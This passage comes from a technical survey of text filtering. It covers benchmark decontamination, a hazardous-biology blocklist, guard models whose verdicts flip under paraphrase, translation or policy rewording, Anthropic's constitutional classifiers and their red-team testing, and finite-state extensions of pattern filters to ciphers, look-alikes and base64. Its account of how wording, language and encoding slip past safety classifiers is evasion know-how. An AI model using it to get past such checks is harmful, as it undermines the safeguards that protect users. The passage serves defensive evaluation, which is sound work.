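String matching gets a fairer test under a narrower definition of overlap. In *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026), a training problem and a test problem overlapped only if they were the same problem, possibly in different words, or if the training item gave away the solution. The study covered 16 public collections of mathematics problems that developers use for training, with 1.67 million items in all. Two reviewers judged 594 pairs without knowing what any filter had decided. They agreed on 89.4%, and a further review settled the rest.

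The first two columns of the table come from 146 pairs that Xin set aside for the final test. The last column shows how many items each rule would remove from the full collections.

| Rule for removing an item | Overlaps found | Flagged pairs that were overlaps | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7% | 100% | 82 |
| Exact match or shared word runs | 30% | 70% | 1,021 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 88% | 67% | 2,720 |
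| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 99% | 16% | 16,067 |
| Mainly a language model's judgement | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The "overlaps found" column covers only pairs that the search software had already proposed, so the true shares could be lower. String matching missed most of the overlaps here, but it found 30% of them, compared with at most 11% in the Olmo 3 data. Part of the difference may come from the subject, since one study used mathematics and the other programming, but a definition of overlap closer to paraphrase probably helped.

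Word overlap also caused false alarms. Xin estimated that only 18% of the pairs that word overlap flagged among the other 448 were real overlaps. Writers of mathematics problems often reuse a template with new numbers, so two problems can have almost the same words but different answers. Loose embedding thresholds also cause false alarms, on a larger scale. The reviewers examined 59 items that the 0.80 threshold would remove and found that 52 were different problems.

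### A blocklist for hazardous biology

String matching has done much better at removing a whole subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They filtered the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To avoid using dangerous material, they tested the models on a public benchmark of related but less sensitive knowledge.

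A language model built the blocklist by extracting technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects, then confirmed in a second pass that each term was relevant on its own. The researchers counted each term's occurrences in these papers and in papers on general biology, and kept the term only if at least 40% were in the first group. A document failed the filter if it contained two or more of the remaining 6,178 terms.

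O'Brien and colleagues compared the blocklist alone with the blocklist plus a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise the unwanted material. The classifier rechecked flagged documents and could restore them. In the version shown here, they used it only for the last stage of training, which uses a smaller and more scientific collection. Both biology tests have four options per question, so guessing gives 25%.

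| Filter | Removed, main stage | Removed, last stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, without seeing the options | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier in the last stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the blocklist alone, models scored at the level of guessing on the harder biology test, and their general knowledge scores fell by half a point. Adding the classifier kept more documents and made little difference to the biology scores. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, but they could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

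One possible explanation is that nobody was rewriting the documents to get past the list. Scientists who had never heard of the list wrote the papers in their field's standard vocabulary, and the blocklist came from similar papers. This clearly helped, but the test data shows that the list still worked after some rewriting.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles, and included these rewrites when they tested the filter. In one test set, about 7,300 of the 9,800 unwanted documents were rewrites. The blocklist caught 98% of the 9,800 and missed roughly 200. Even if every miss was a rewrite, it caught more than 97% of the rewrites.

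The experiment shows that a word list can still work when a text changes genre but keeps its vocabulary. This is a much weaker result than showing that the list works however a text is rewritten. A lecture on a virus still has to name the virus, and the model that did the rewriting had no reason to avoid technical terms. Explaining the same ideas in everyday words would be a different test, and so would translating the text, since the main training data was in English.

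The task was also easier than filtering a chatbot's answers in two respects. The filter judged whole documents, so a scientific paper had many chances to match terms on the 6,178-term list. Missing a few documents did little harm, because a model learns a subject such as virology from many of them, whereas the office chatbot would reveal the secret if the filter missed a single answer telling Dana about the party.

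The researchers also accepted many false alarms. In the test set with the rewrites, only 58% of the documents that the blocklist flagged were on the unwanted subjects, and the figure fell to 44% when they added ordinary web pages. The blocklist removed about the same share of documents as the one for C4. A developer with hundreds of millions of other documents may accept losing a large amount of harmless biology text, but a chatbot that refused to discuss ordinary biology would annoy its users.

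### Decontamination in late 2026

Some developers still rely on n-grams and acknowledge what they miss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a search for shared runs of eight tokens. The software extends each match as far as it can and scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare phrases. The developers removed 88,625 documents this way. About 172,000 of the 197,000 matches were nearly exact, so the search was useful, but the report states that it will not find paraphrased or translated test questions.

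This gap matters more than it used to, because developers now rewrite training data on a large scale. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic. About three quarters of the tokens its developers kept from public web datasets were also rephrasings, translations into English, or questions and answers that models had written from web pages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of more than a trillion tokens translated across 36 languages. Its makers also used n-grams to decontaminate it, but noted that translated test questions can escape simple text matching. Developers who rewrite training data have the original text, so they can check it for test questions before rewriting it.

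N-gram searches in languages other than English have had mixed results. For *Jais 3* (2026), a model centred on Arabic, developers first replaced variant spellings of Arabic letters with a single form. In one stage of the data, the search then flagged 1,955 lines, and reviewers judged only three to be false alarms. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), matching removed 60,367 of the 346,751 examples (17.4%) in one multilingual dataset, and the developers say most of these were false alarms. Matching removed only 47 of the 219,223 examples in another multilingual dataset.

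Other developers add methods that compare content. For *IronLLM* (2026), a family of small models for robots and other devices, developers used n-grams on the pretraining data. For the later instruction data, they used embeddings to propose similar pairs, which a language model and then a person checked.

NVIDIA published a more detailed test of such a system in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The system uses n-grams and embeddings to pick out possible matches, and Claude Opus 4.6 then judges whether having the training item would give a model an unfair advantage on the test question. The researchers altered the questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways, each at four strengths, and measured how many the system found. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has long descriptions of computing tasks, n-grams alone found 26% of the altered questions, embeddings alone found 61%, and the judge found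 88%. None of the three wrongly flagged any of 731 questions from another benchmark.

With all three methods together, the share found depended on the kind of change:

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Random changes to characters | 88.5% | 84.8% |
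| More abstract version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words left out at random | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The lower figures partly understate the system's performance, because the strongest changes can leave too little of a question for anyone to recognise. The system relied on the judge for almost all of the translations it found. It also found real cases in NVIDIA's data, including mathematics benchmark problems translated into Chinese. Some of these required a new quantity calculated from the original answer, and they shared almost no n-grams with the English versions.

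The judge considers only pairs that n-grams or embeddings have proposed, so it can't catch a pair that both methods missed. The absence of false alarms may also make the results look better than they are, because the 731 harmless questions came from a different benchmark and weren't the kind that caused trouble for Xin, which had the same template but different numbers. NVIDIA and Xin disagree about whether to remove such questions. NVIDIA's instructions allow the judge to remove a problem that differs from a test question only in its numbers, if it would give a large enough advantage. For example, its system caught a well-known puzzle about a short journey, with the distance changed from 500 metres to 50. Under Xin's definition, it is a mistake to remove a problem whose new numbers change the answer.

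## Experiments on classifiers trained to judge meaning

NVIDIA's judge caught many rewritten test questions that string matching missed. Developers apply the same idea to chatbots with guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether another model's input or output is acceptable. If a guard model responded only to meaning, it would give the same verdict on a text and on every paraphrase or translation of it. Researchers can test this by rewriting a text and checking whether the verdict changes.

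### From a text to a verdict

Many guards, including Meta's Llama Guard, give their verdict as a word. The guard reads a policy, the user's prompt and the chatbot's response, and assigns probabilities to "safe" and "unsafe" as the next token. One simple way to combine these into a score is

s = P(safe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe)).

If "safe" has a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The software blocks the response if the score is below a threshold, usually 0.5.

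A lower threshold misses fewer harmful texts but raises more false alarms, and 0.5 is not always a good choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that two popular guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, did best when they flagged any text with a probability of harm above roughly 0.1.

A guard can also score a response while the chatbot is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small guard that estimates the probability that the response so far is unsafe after each token. It stops the response if the estimate reaches 0.975 once or 0.70 on two tokens in a row. The higher limit catches short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that drift into harm.

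The model scores text using patterns it learned in training, and nothing in the procedure ensures that two wordings with the same meaning get similar scores.

### Altered spelling and negated hate

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of classifiers that detect hate speech. The researchers wrote short test cases and kept the 3,728 on which at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label. They sorted these into 29 tests that each isolate one feature, such as a swapped letter or a negation. They then tested two commercial products and two versions of BERT, an early language model, which they had trained on about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. The table gives the percentage of cases that each classifier labelled correctly, for three of the four.

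| Test | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate stated plainly | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Hate phrased as a question | 80.7 | 75.0 | 99.3 |
| Hate phrased as an opinion | 85.7 | 75.9 | 98.5 |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 |
| Spaces added between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Digits in place of letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |
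| Hateful phrase negated, so not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hateful phrase quoted in order to denounce it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

The fourth model, SiftNinja, labelled nearly everything harmless and recognised only 9% of the hateful cases.

Perspective handled questions and opinions very well, but it flagged almost every sentence of the form "No [group] deserves to die". Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on keywords, which would explain why a hateful phrase set off the classifier even when the rest of the sentence reversed its meaning. They also warned that a good result on one test shows only that a model lacks that particular weakness, so Perspective's results on questions and opinions are not enough to show that it responds to meaning. These models are old now, but the method is still in use, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages,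 with new kinds of altered spelling for Arabic and Mandarin.

### Label flips under paraphrase

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran the most direct test of closure under paraphrase. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. The same model then paraphrased each answer several times and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning. The researchers scored the answers and the paraphrases that passed this check with six open guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma.

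The researchers measured the label flip rate, which is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the guard's verdict. They calculated it separately for three bands, according to how the guard scored the original response:

- For responses that scored 0.25 or less (clearly unsafe), the rate ran from 35.7% to 75.0%, depending on the guard.
- Between 0.25 and 0.75, it ran from 23.6% to 83.3%.
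- For responses that scored 0.75 or more (clearly safe), it was between 0.06% and 0.80%.

Even when a paraphrase preserves the original meaning, a change in the classifier's verdict doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. Depending on what the user had asked, it may have wrongly flagged the first or wrongly passed the second.

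The unsafe band may have held very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the counts, but some limits can be worked out from the percentages. A rate of 0.06% in the safe band is possible only with more than 1,500 responses, because a single flip among fewer would round to a higher figure. In the unsafe band, the smallest counts that match the published rates are 5 out of 14 for the smaller Granite Guardian, 17 out of 32 for the smaller ShieldGemma and 3 out of 4 for the smaller Llama Guard, though multiples of these would fit equally well. If the first really was 5 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval around 35.7% runs from about 16% to 61%, and the rates are too imprecise to rank the six guards.

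The paraphrases may not all have kept the original meaning. The researchers tested their judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and 64% of the pairs it accepted met the standard for near-equivalence. Precision passed 90% only when they counted just its most confident answers, which included 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. The judge was probably more precise in the experiment, since most of the test pairs were not meant as paraphrases. It accepted 57% of the equivalent test pairs and about 10% of the others. At those rates, if four in five of Qwen's paraphrases were sound, about 96% of those it accepted would be too. But one bad paraphrase is enough to count as a flip, and a set of ten accepted paraphrases would have about a one in three chance of containing one. This estimate assumes that the judge was no worse at spotting its own mistakes than other people's, which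 is optimistic when the same small model writes and judges the paraphrases.

Bad paraphrases would also help explain the gap between the bands. A paraphrase that loses part of the meaning can easily turn a hateful remark into a mild one, but it usually leaves harmless text harmless. In one example, a statement that mentally disabled people should be kept apart from society scored 0.26, and a version recommending this "for their own protection" scored 0.87. The guard should have caught both, but the second adds a justification that the first lacks.

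Some of the evidence doesn't depend on Qwen's judgement. The researchers also wrote and checked a set of refusals by hand, then used Llama Guard 3 8B to score them as answers to many prompts. Every refusal averaged at least 0.95 across the prompts. But on at least one prompt, "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" scored 0.96 lower than a longer, more formal refusal. Such failures must be rare, given the averages, but they are hard to excuse because a refusal is safe whatever the prompt.

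The guard may have been reacting to the prompt rather than the response. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses, each containing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. An early version of their guard flagged both responses in 45.8% of pairs, neither in 40.4%, and only the unsafe one in 13.9%. It never flagged only the safe one. A guard that judged responses badly would sometimes make that mistake, so they concluded that theirs was deciding from the prompt. Training the guard further on matched responses and combining the result with the original model cut false alarms by 38% on six English benchmarks.

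### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to remove the flips by training each guard to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. The method needs no human labels:

1. The guard scores every paraphrase in a set.
2. The software converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and uses the quartiles to check whether the scores are lopsided.
3. It picks a target. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, the 40th.
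4. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95. The two high scores skew the set, so the rule sets the target at 0.15 rather than at the mean of 0.40. This keeps the target close to the majority of the scores, with a slight bias towards caution.

The target comes from the guard's own scores, so if the guard is wrong about most of a set, training makes it wrong about the whole set. A guard can also be consistent without being useful. If it labels everything safe, its label flip rate is zero, and the set of responses it blocks is closed because that set is empty. With the mean as the target, the guards moved partway toward this outcome. Scores rose until some guards rated no response clearly unsafe, and accuracy fell. With the lopsidedness rule, accuracy on BeaverTails,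 a benchmark with human labels, rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five guards and hardly changed for the sixth.

The table shows label flip rates, in per cent, before and after this training. The last column is for paraphrases in styles not used in the training: Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic and pirate.

| Guard | Scored 0.25 or less | Scored below 0.5 | Scored 0.5 or more | Scored 0.75 or more, unseen styles |
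|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 → 7.3 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 → 22.2 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 → 9.0 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 → 0.0 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 → 3.0 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 11.5 → 10.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 → 5.3 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 9.7 → 4.0 |

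The first column is the least reliable, although its results look best. A guard's rate in a narrow band can fall just because responses move out of the band. The researchers showed this with temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by a constant. This can't move a score across 0.5, so it changes no verdicts, yet it cut the first-column rate to zero for both ShieldGemma models.

Splitting the responses at 0.5 avoids the problem. The flip rate among responses scored unsafe still fell for all six guards, though by less. Among those scored safe, which were most of the responses, it rose for five of the six, so the total number of flips may have gone up. If ShieldGemma 2B rated 2,000 responses safe, 17 of them would have flipped before training and 71 after. The paper's headline reduction of about 58% does not reflect this because it comes from averages that give each band equal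 weight, whether it held 14 responses or 1,500.

After training, flips in the unseen styles fell for every guard among clearly unsafe responses but rose for three guards among clearly safe ones. Even before training, the rates in the last column were far above the 0.06% to 0.80% for ordinary paraphrases, so a guard that is stable under ordinary paraphrasing can still be unstable when the style is unfamiliar.

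### Rewording the request or the rule

A newer study found that guards for AI agents were much less sensitive to wording. These guards check each action, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took 1,220 labelled actions and reworded only the user's request, in six English versions and five other languages. As a placebo, they also tested a version that changed only the spacing. The placebo alone changed 12.7% of the verdicts from one model, gpt-oss-120b.

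Averaged over the six English rewordings, each general-purpose model's flip rate was at most 1.4 percentage points above its own placebo rate. For the worst of the four guards built for agents, the gap was 3.5 points.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the label flip rates above because Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted individual verdicts, while Pinneri and Louizos counted a response if the label flipped on any of its paraphrases. The agent study also left the action itself unchanged, so a guard could ignore the request with little loss of accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the 19 guards, gave the same 3,660 verdicts with the request removed as it did with the original wording. Its stability is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a reworded chatbot answer.

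The wording of a guard's policy can also affect its judgments. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the rule used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". This is a single case, but it means developers should retest a guard after editing its policy for style.

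### Guards in other languages

Translation changes more verdicts than rewording does. For the nine agent guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that flip rates exceeded the placebo by an average of 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Guards both missed more attacks and blocked more harmless actions. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic, while the larger Nemotron 3.5 blocked 5.0 points more harmless actions. In one extreme case, translating a request for a Paris hotel into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%. The verdicts of the strongest commercial models barely changed.

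Other benchmarks translate the text that the guard has to judge, which is a closer match to filtering a chatbot's output. Tasawong and colleagues translated 600 prompts and responses from English benchmarks into seven Southeast Asian languages by machine, then had fluent speakers correct them. They measured how well each guard's scores separated harmful from harmless text across all possible thresholds, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Averaged over 20 models, the result for responses was 5.7 points lower than in English, and Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages. The models differed a great deal:

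| Model | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 82.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 92.1 | 86.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 88.1 | 77.2 |
| Google Model Armor | 67.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 27B | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Gemma-SEA-LION, a general-purpose model whose training included a lot of Southeast Asian text, shows no gap. Size and age don't reliably predict the gap, since Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 but lost twice as much. Part of the gap may come from the translations, because the annotators were allowed to make the wording ruder where that sounded more natural.

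The researchers also tested responses about local customs and taboos. The guards scored about 21 points lower on these in both English and the regional languages, so the problem was missing cultural knowledge, and a perfect translation into English would not have helped.

Newer guards have narrowed the language gap but not closed it. Lenin and colleagues trained a multilingual version of their guard and tested it on the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages. It missed 4.6% of the harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. About 280 of the responses were harmful, so it missed roughly 13 in English and 63 in Hindi. Translation into Hindi must therefore have made it miss around 50 responses that it caught in English. The gap may be wider for text the developers have not seen, because they used the guard's failures on this benchmark to create some of its training data. Even so, it had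 the best overall score among the open guards they compared.

Guards often let harmful text through in languages they handle poorly. In a multilingual test in *SingGuard* (2026), 96% of the responses that Llama Guard 3 flagged were harmful, but it flagged only 57% of all the harmful responses. English results can also make a guard look better than it is. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests guards on policies for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, and called the English scores a "deceptive ceiling".

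### Constitutional classifiers

Most of the guard models in these experiments are small and open, but companies can build stronger ones for a narrow purpose. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers protect its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" describing permitted and forbidden content, has language models generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

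The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or 19 extra refusals, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads each output together with the conversation that led to it. This matters because the receiver has the conversation too. If Dana has just asked whether there is a party, the reply "Yes, on Friday" tells her that there is one and when it is, though the words reveal nothing by themselves.

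A classifier that reads the whole exchange needs about 50% more compute than the first version, so Anthropic added a first stage that needs little compute. As Claude writes, it produces internal activations, which are lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total to a probability of harm. The probe needs almost no extra compute because Claude has already produced the activations. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

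The final system used 40 times less compute than running the full exchange classifier on everything. If that classifier added about 36% to the model's compute (1.5 times 23.7%), the new overhead would be around 1%. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. For a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day, this would mean 5,000 blocked answers, compared with 38,000 at the earlier rate. Some of those answers would be correctly blocked, so the false-refusal rate is below 0.05%.

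Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single method that would make the guarded model answer eight forbidden questions. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found one that got all eight answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. An earlier comparison, made before the low-compute first stage was added, suggests that reading the conversation helped. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

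This is a lower standard than closure, which only formal verification could establish. But it may be close to what Anthropic needs if the main danger is a method that many people could reuse.

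## Which rewritings a pattern filter can be extended to cover

If a rewriting follows a fixed rule, such as a letter shift, developers can extend a pattern filter and prove that it catches every rewritten version of what it already caught. The proof relies on a theorem about finite-state machines, and translation and free paraphrase don't meet the theorem's conditions. With a guard model, developers can only measure how it responds to rewording.

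### Regular languages

A finite-state automaton is a machine that reads a text one character at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and a table gives the next state for each combination of current state and character. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a text if it is in one of them when the text ends. Its current state is its only memory, so it can't look back at what it has read.

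An automaton that detects "party" needs six states, numbered 0 to 5 by how many letters of the word it has just read. It starts in state 0. A p takes it to state 1, an a then takes it to state 2, and so on. A wrong letter sends it back to 0, or to 1 if that letter is a p. State 5 is the accepting state, and the automaton stays there whatever comes next.

A set of strings is a regular language if some finite-state automaton accepts exactly those strings. Stephen Kleene proved in 1951 that regular expressions describe exactly these languages. Any finite set of strings is regular, as are the union of two regular languages and the set of all strings not in a given regular language. Each of the three filters for Dana's party therefore blocks a regular language.

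### Transducers

A finite-state transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads input. Each entry in its table gives the next state and the characters to write, if any. A transducer needs only one state to shift every letter one place along the alphabet. It writes b when it reads a, c when it reads b, and so on, up to z, for which it writes a.

Transducers can also handle rules that depend on context. Kaplan and Kay (1994) used them for pronunciation rules in *Regular Models of Phonological Rule Systems*. In one example, an abstract sound N at the end of a prefix becomes m before p, b or m, and n elsewhere, which gives "impractical" but "intractable". The transducer reads N before the next letter, so it keeps both m and n as possible outputs, then drops the one that the next letter rules out.

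The theorem that matters for filters concerns the image of a regular language, meaning everything a transducer can turn its members into. If L is a regular language and T is a finite-state transducer, then

T(L) = {y : T can turn some x in L into y}

is also regular. The proof builds an automaton for T(L) from T and an automaton A that accepts L:

1. Each state of the new automaton is a pair (a, t), where a is a state of A and t is a state of T.
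2. If A can go from a to a′ by reading c, and T can go from t to t′ by reading c and writing d, then the new automaton can go from (a, t) to (a′, t′) by reading d. If T writes nothing at that step, the new automaton moves without reading anything.
3. The new automaton accepts if both states in the pair are accepting.

As it reads y, this machine tracks every x that T could have turned into y and accepts if any of them is in L. If A has 6 states and T has 3, the machine needs at most 18. It may have several possible moves at once, but a standard construction turns it into an automaton with only one move per character, sometimes with many more states.

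If a filter blocks a regular language B, the developer can extend it to block both B and T(B), and the result is still a pattern filter. The extension adds exactly the texts that T can produce from a blocked original, so the pattern's old errors remain. For example, if T shifts letters, an extended word list containing "party" still misses the shifted form of "celebration", and it now blocks the sentence about the contract in both its original and shifted forms.

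The condition on T is sufficient but not necessary. No transducer can reverse texts of arbitrary length, because it would have to store the whole text before writing the first letter. But Kaplan and Kay note that reversing every string in a regular language produces another regular language. A filter for "party" can therefore cover reversed text by looking for "ytrap".

The same theorem lets a developer apply a pattern while a model is still writing. Models produce tokens, and Koo, Liu and He (2024) observed in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* that a transducer can turn tokens back into characters. They combine this transducer with an automaton for the pattern to get an automaton that reads tokens and recognises "foo" whether the model writes it as one token or as "f" and "oo". At each step, the software rules out tokens that would break the pattern. Koo and colleagues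 wanted models to produce valid computer formats, but the same method can enforce a ban, since the texts outside a regular language also form a regular language.

*Transducing Language Models* (2026) describes how to combine a transducer with a language model by adding up the probabilities of all the original texts that the transducer converts to the same output. For example, this turns a model of DNA sequences into a model of amino-acid sequences.

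### Letter shifts, look-alikes and misspellings

For the one-place shift, the extended filter needs only one more pattern. The regular expression `part+y.*friday` becomes `qbsu+z.*gsjebz`, which catches "Uif qbsuz jt po Gsjebz." Covering all 25 shifts takes 25 patterns. Even these can cause false alarms, because a shift sometimes turns one English word into another. Seven places along the alphabet, "cheer" becomes "jolly". (A cipher whose key the filter lacks may have far too many possible keys for this approach.)

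Look-alike characters are also easy to cover. If each letter of a six-letter word has five forms, the word can be written in 15,625 ways. A word list needs an entry for each, but a regular expression can match them all with six bracketed sets of five characters.

A pattern filter can cover misspellings if the number of edits is limited. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For any word and any maximum distance, there is a Levenshtein automaton that accepts exactly the strings within that distance of the word. Its states record how many letters of the word it has passed and how many edits it has used. For "party" and at most one edit, there are 6 × 2 = 12 states. On reading "partty", the automaton passes p, a, r and t with no edits, treats the second t as an insertion,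 then reads y and accepts.

If only the 26 lower-case letters count, 281 strings are exactly one edit away from "party": 125 substitutions, 5 deletions and 151 insertions. Most are meaningless, but they include "part", "parts", "pasty" and "parity". A filter that blocked every word within one edit of "party" would block a great deal of ordinary English.

A pattern filter can cover edited versions of a word only if the number of edits is limited. Enough single edits turn any text into any other, so a filter that had to block every string one edit away from any string it blocked would block either nothing or everything. A Levenshtein automaton matches only the strings within a fixed number of edits of a word, so one more edit can produce a string it doesn't match.

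### The traces of a word in base64

Base64 takes a text three bytes at a time. An ordinary English letter occupies one byte, which is eight bits, so a block has 24 bits. The encoder divides these into four groups of six and writes one of 64 characters for each group. The letters "sec", for example, are

01110011 01100101 01100011,

which the encoder regroups as

011100 110110 010101 100011.

These are the numbers 28, 54, 21 and 35, and base64 writes them as c, 2, V and j.

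The result for a word depends on where it falls in the blocks. There are only three possibilities, so "secret" always leaves one of three traces:

| Text | Characters before "secret" in its first block | Base64 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| my secret | 0 | bXkgc2VjcmV0 | c2VjcmV0 |
| the secret | 1 | dGhlIHNlY3JldA== | NlY3Jld |
| a secret | 2 | YSBzZWNyZXQ= | zZWNyZX |

Two of the traces are shorter because they leave out any edge character that mixes bits from "secret" with bits from the neighbouring text. Such a character changes with that text.

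*Searching for Content in Base-64 Strings* (Holmes, 2017) describes this technique for searching files, and YARA, a tool that finds malicious software by pattern, has it built in. A newer version, YARA-X, finds the traces by encoding the word three times, with zero, one and two dummy characters in front, and trimming the parts of each result that surrounding text could change.

Short words cause more false alarms because they leave shorter traces. A YARA-X test uses the word "foo", whose traces are Zm9v, Zvb and mb2. A given three-character trace has a 1 in 64³ (262,144) chance of matching at a random position in base64. People use base64 to embed pictures in text, and the bytes of a compressed picture are close to random. A one-megabyte picture becomes about 1.33 million characters, so the two three-character traces of "foo" would turn up about ten times in total. The shortest traces of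 "secret" have seven characters, and each has only about a 1 in 4.4 trillion chance of matching at a random position.

Trimming causes most of these false alarms because it discards some of the information about the word, so different texts can produce the same trimmed string. YARA's documentation gives the example of "This program cannot" and "Dhis program cannow". By the image theorem, an exact pattern exists, and a developer can build it by keeping the edge characters and listing their possible values. The character before NlY3Jld must be H, X, n or 3, and the one after it must be a capital letter from A to P. For a three-letter word, each exact pattern matches at a random position with a probability of 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 16.8 million. A one-megabyte picture would then set off the filter for "foo" about one time in five.

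InQuest's *Base64 Encoded Regular Expressions for Fun and Profit* describes a tool that converts any regular expression, not just a single word, into one that matches base64-encoded text. One pattern of about 70 characters, for a command that opens the Windows calculator in any mix of upper and lower case, grew to several thousand characters. Changing a letter's case changes the encoded characters, and YARA's base64 search can't be combined with its option to ignore case.

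### Reducing text to a canonical form

A developer can also leave the pattern alone and convert the text to a canonical form before checking it. A canonical form is a single text that represents a whole class of equivalent texts. If c(x) is the canonical form of x, then c(x) = c(y) exactly when x and y are equivalent. A filter that checks only c(x) treats all members of a class alike, so the set it blocks is closed. For example, converting to lower case turns "Party", "PARTY" and "party" into "party".

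If c is a finite-state transducer, this method and the extended pattern can block exactly the same texts. The image theorem also works in reverse, so the texts that a transducer turns into members of a regular language also form a regular language. In practice, the extended pattern is longer, while this method needs an extra step for each text.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, has a canonical form for look-alikes. Under the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), software computes a "skeleton" of a string, in four main steps:

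1. Split accented letters into a plain letter and an accent.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with a standard look-alike from a published table.
4. Split accented letters again, in case the third step produced any.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. For example, "paypal" matches a version in which the a's are Cyrillic letters. (For scripts that run from right to left, the software first puts the characters in display order.)

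Skeletons also merge strings that a reader would tell apart. If x looks like y and y looks like z, all three get the same skeleton, even if x and z look different. The Unicode Consortium accepts that this makes the test too broad in some cases, because measuring how similar two characters look would take more data and computing power. Removing invisible characters can also merge different words. In Persian, one such character distinguishes "a letter" from "names of". The table changes between versions, so software must recompute any stored skeletons after an update.

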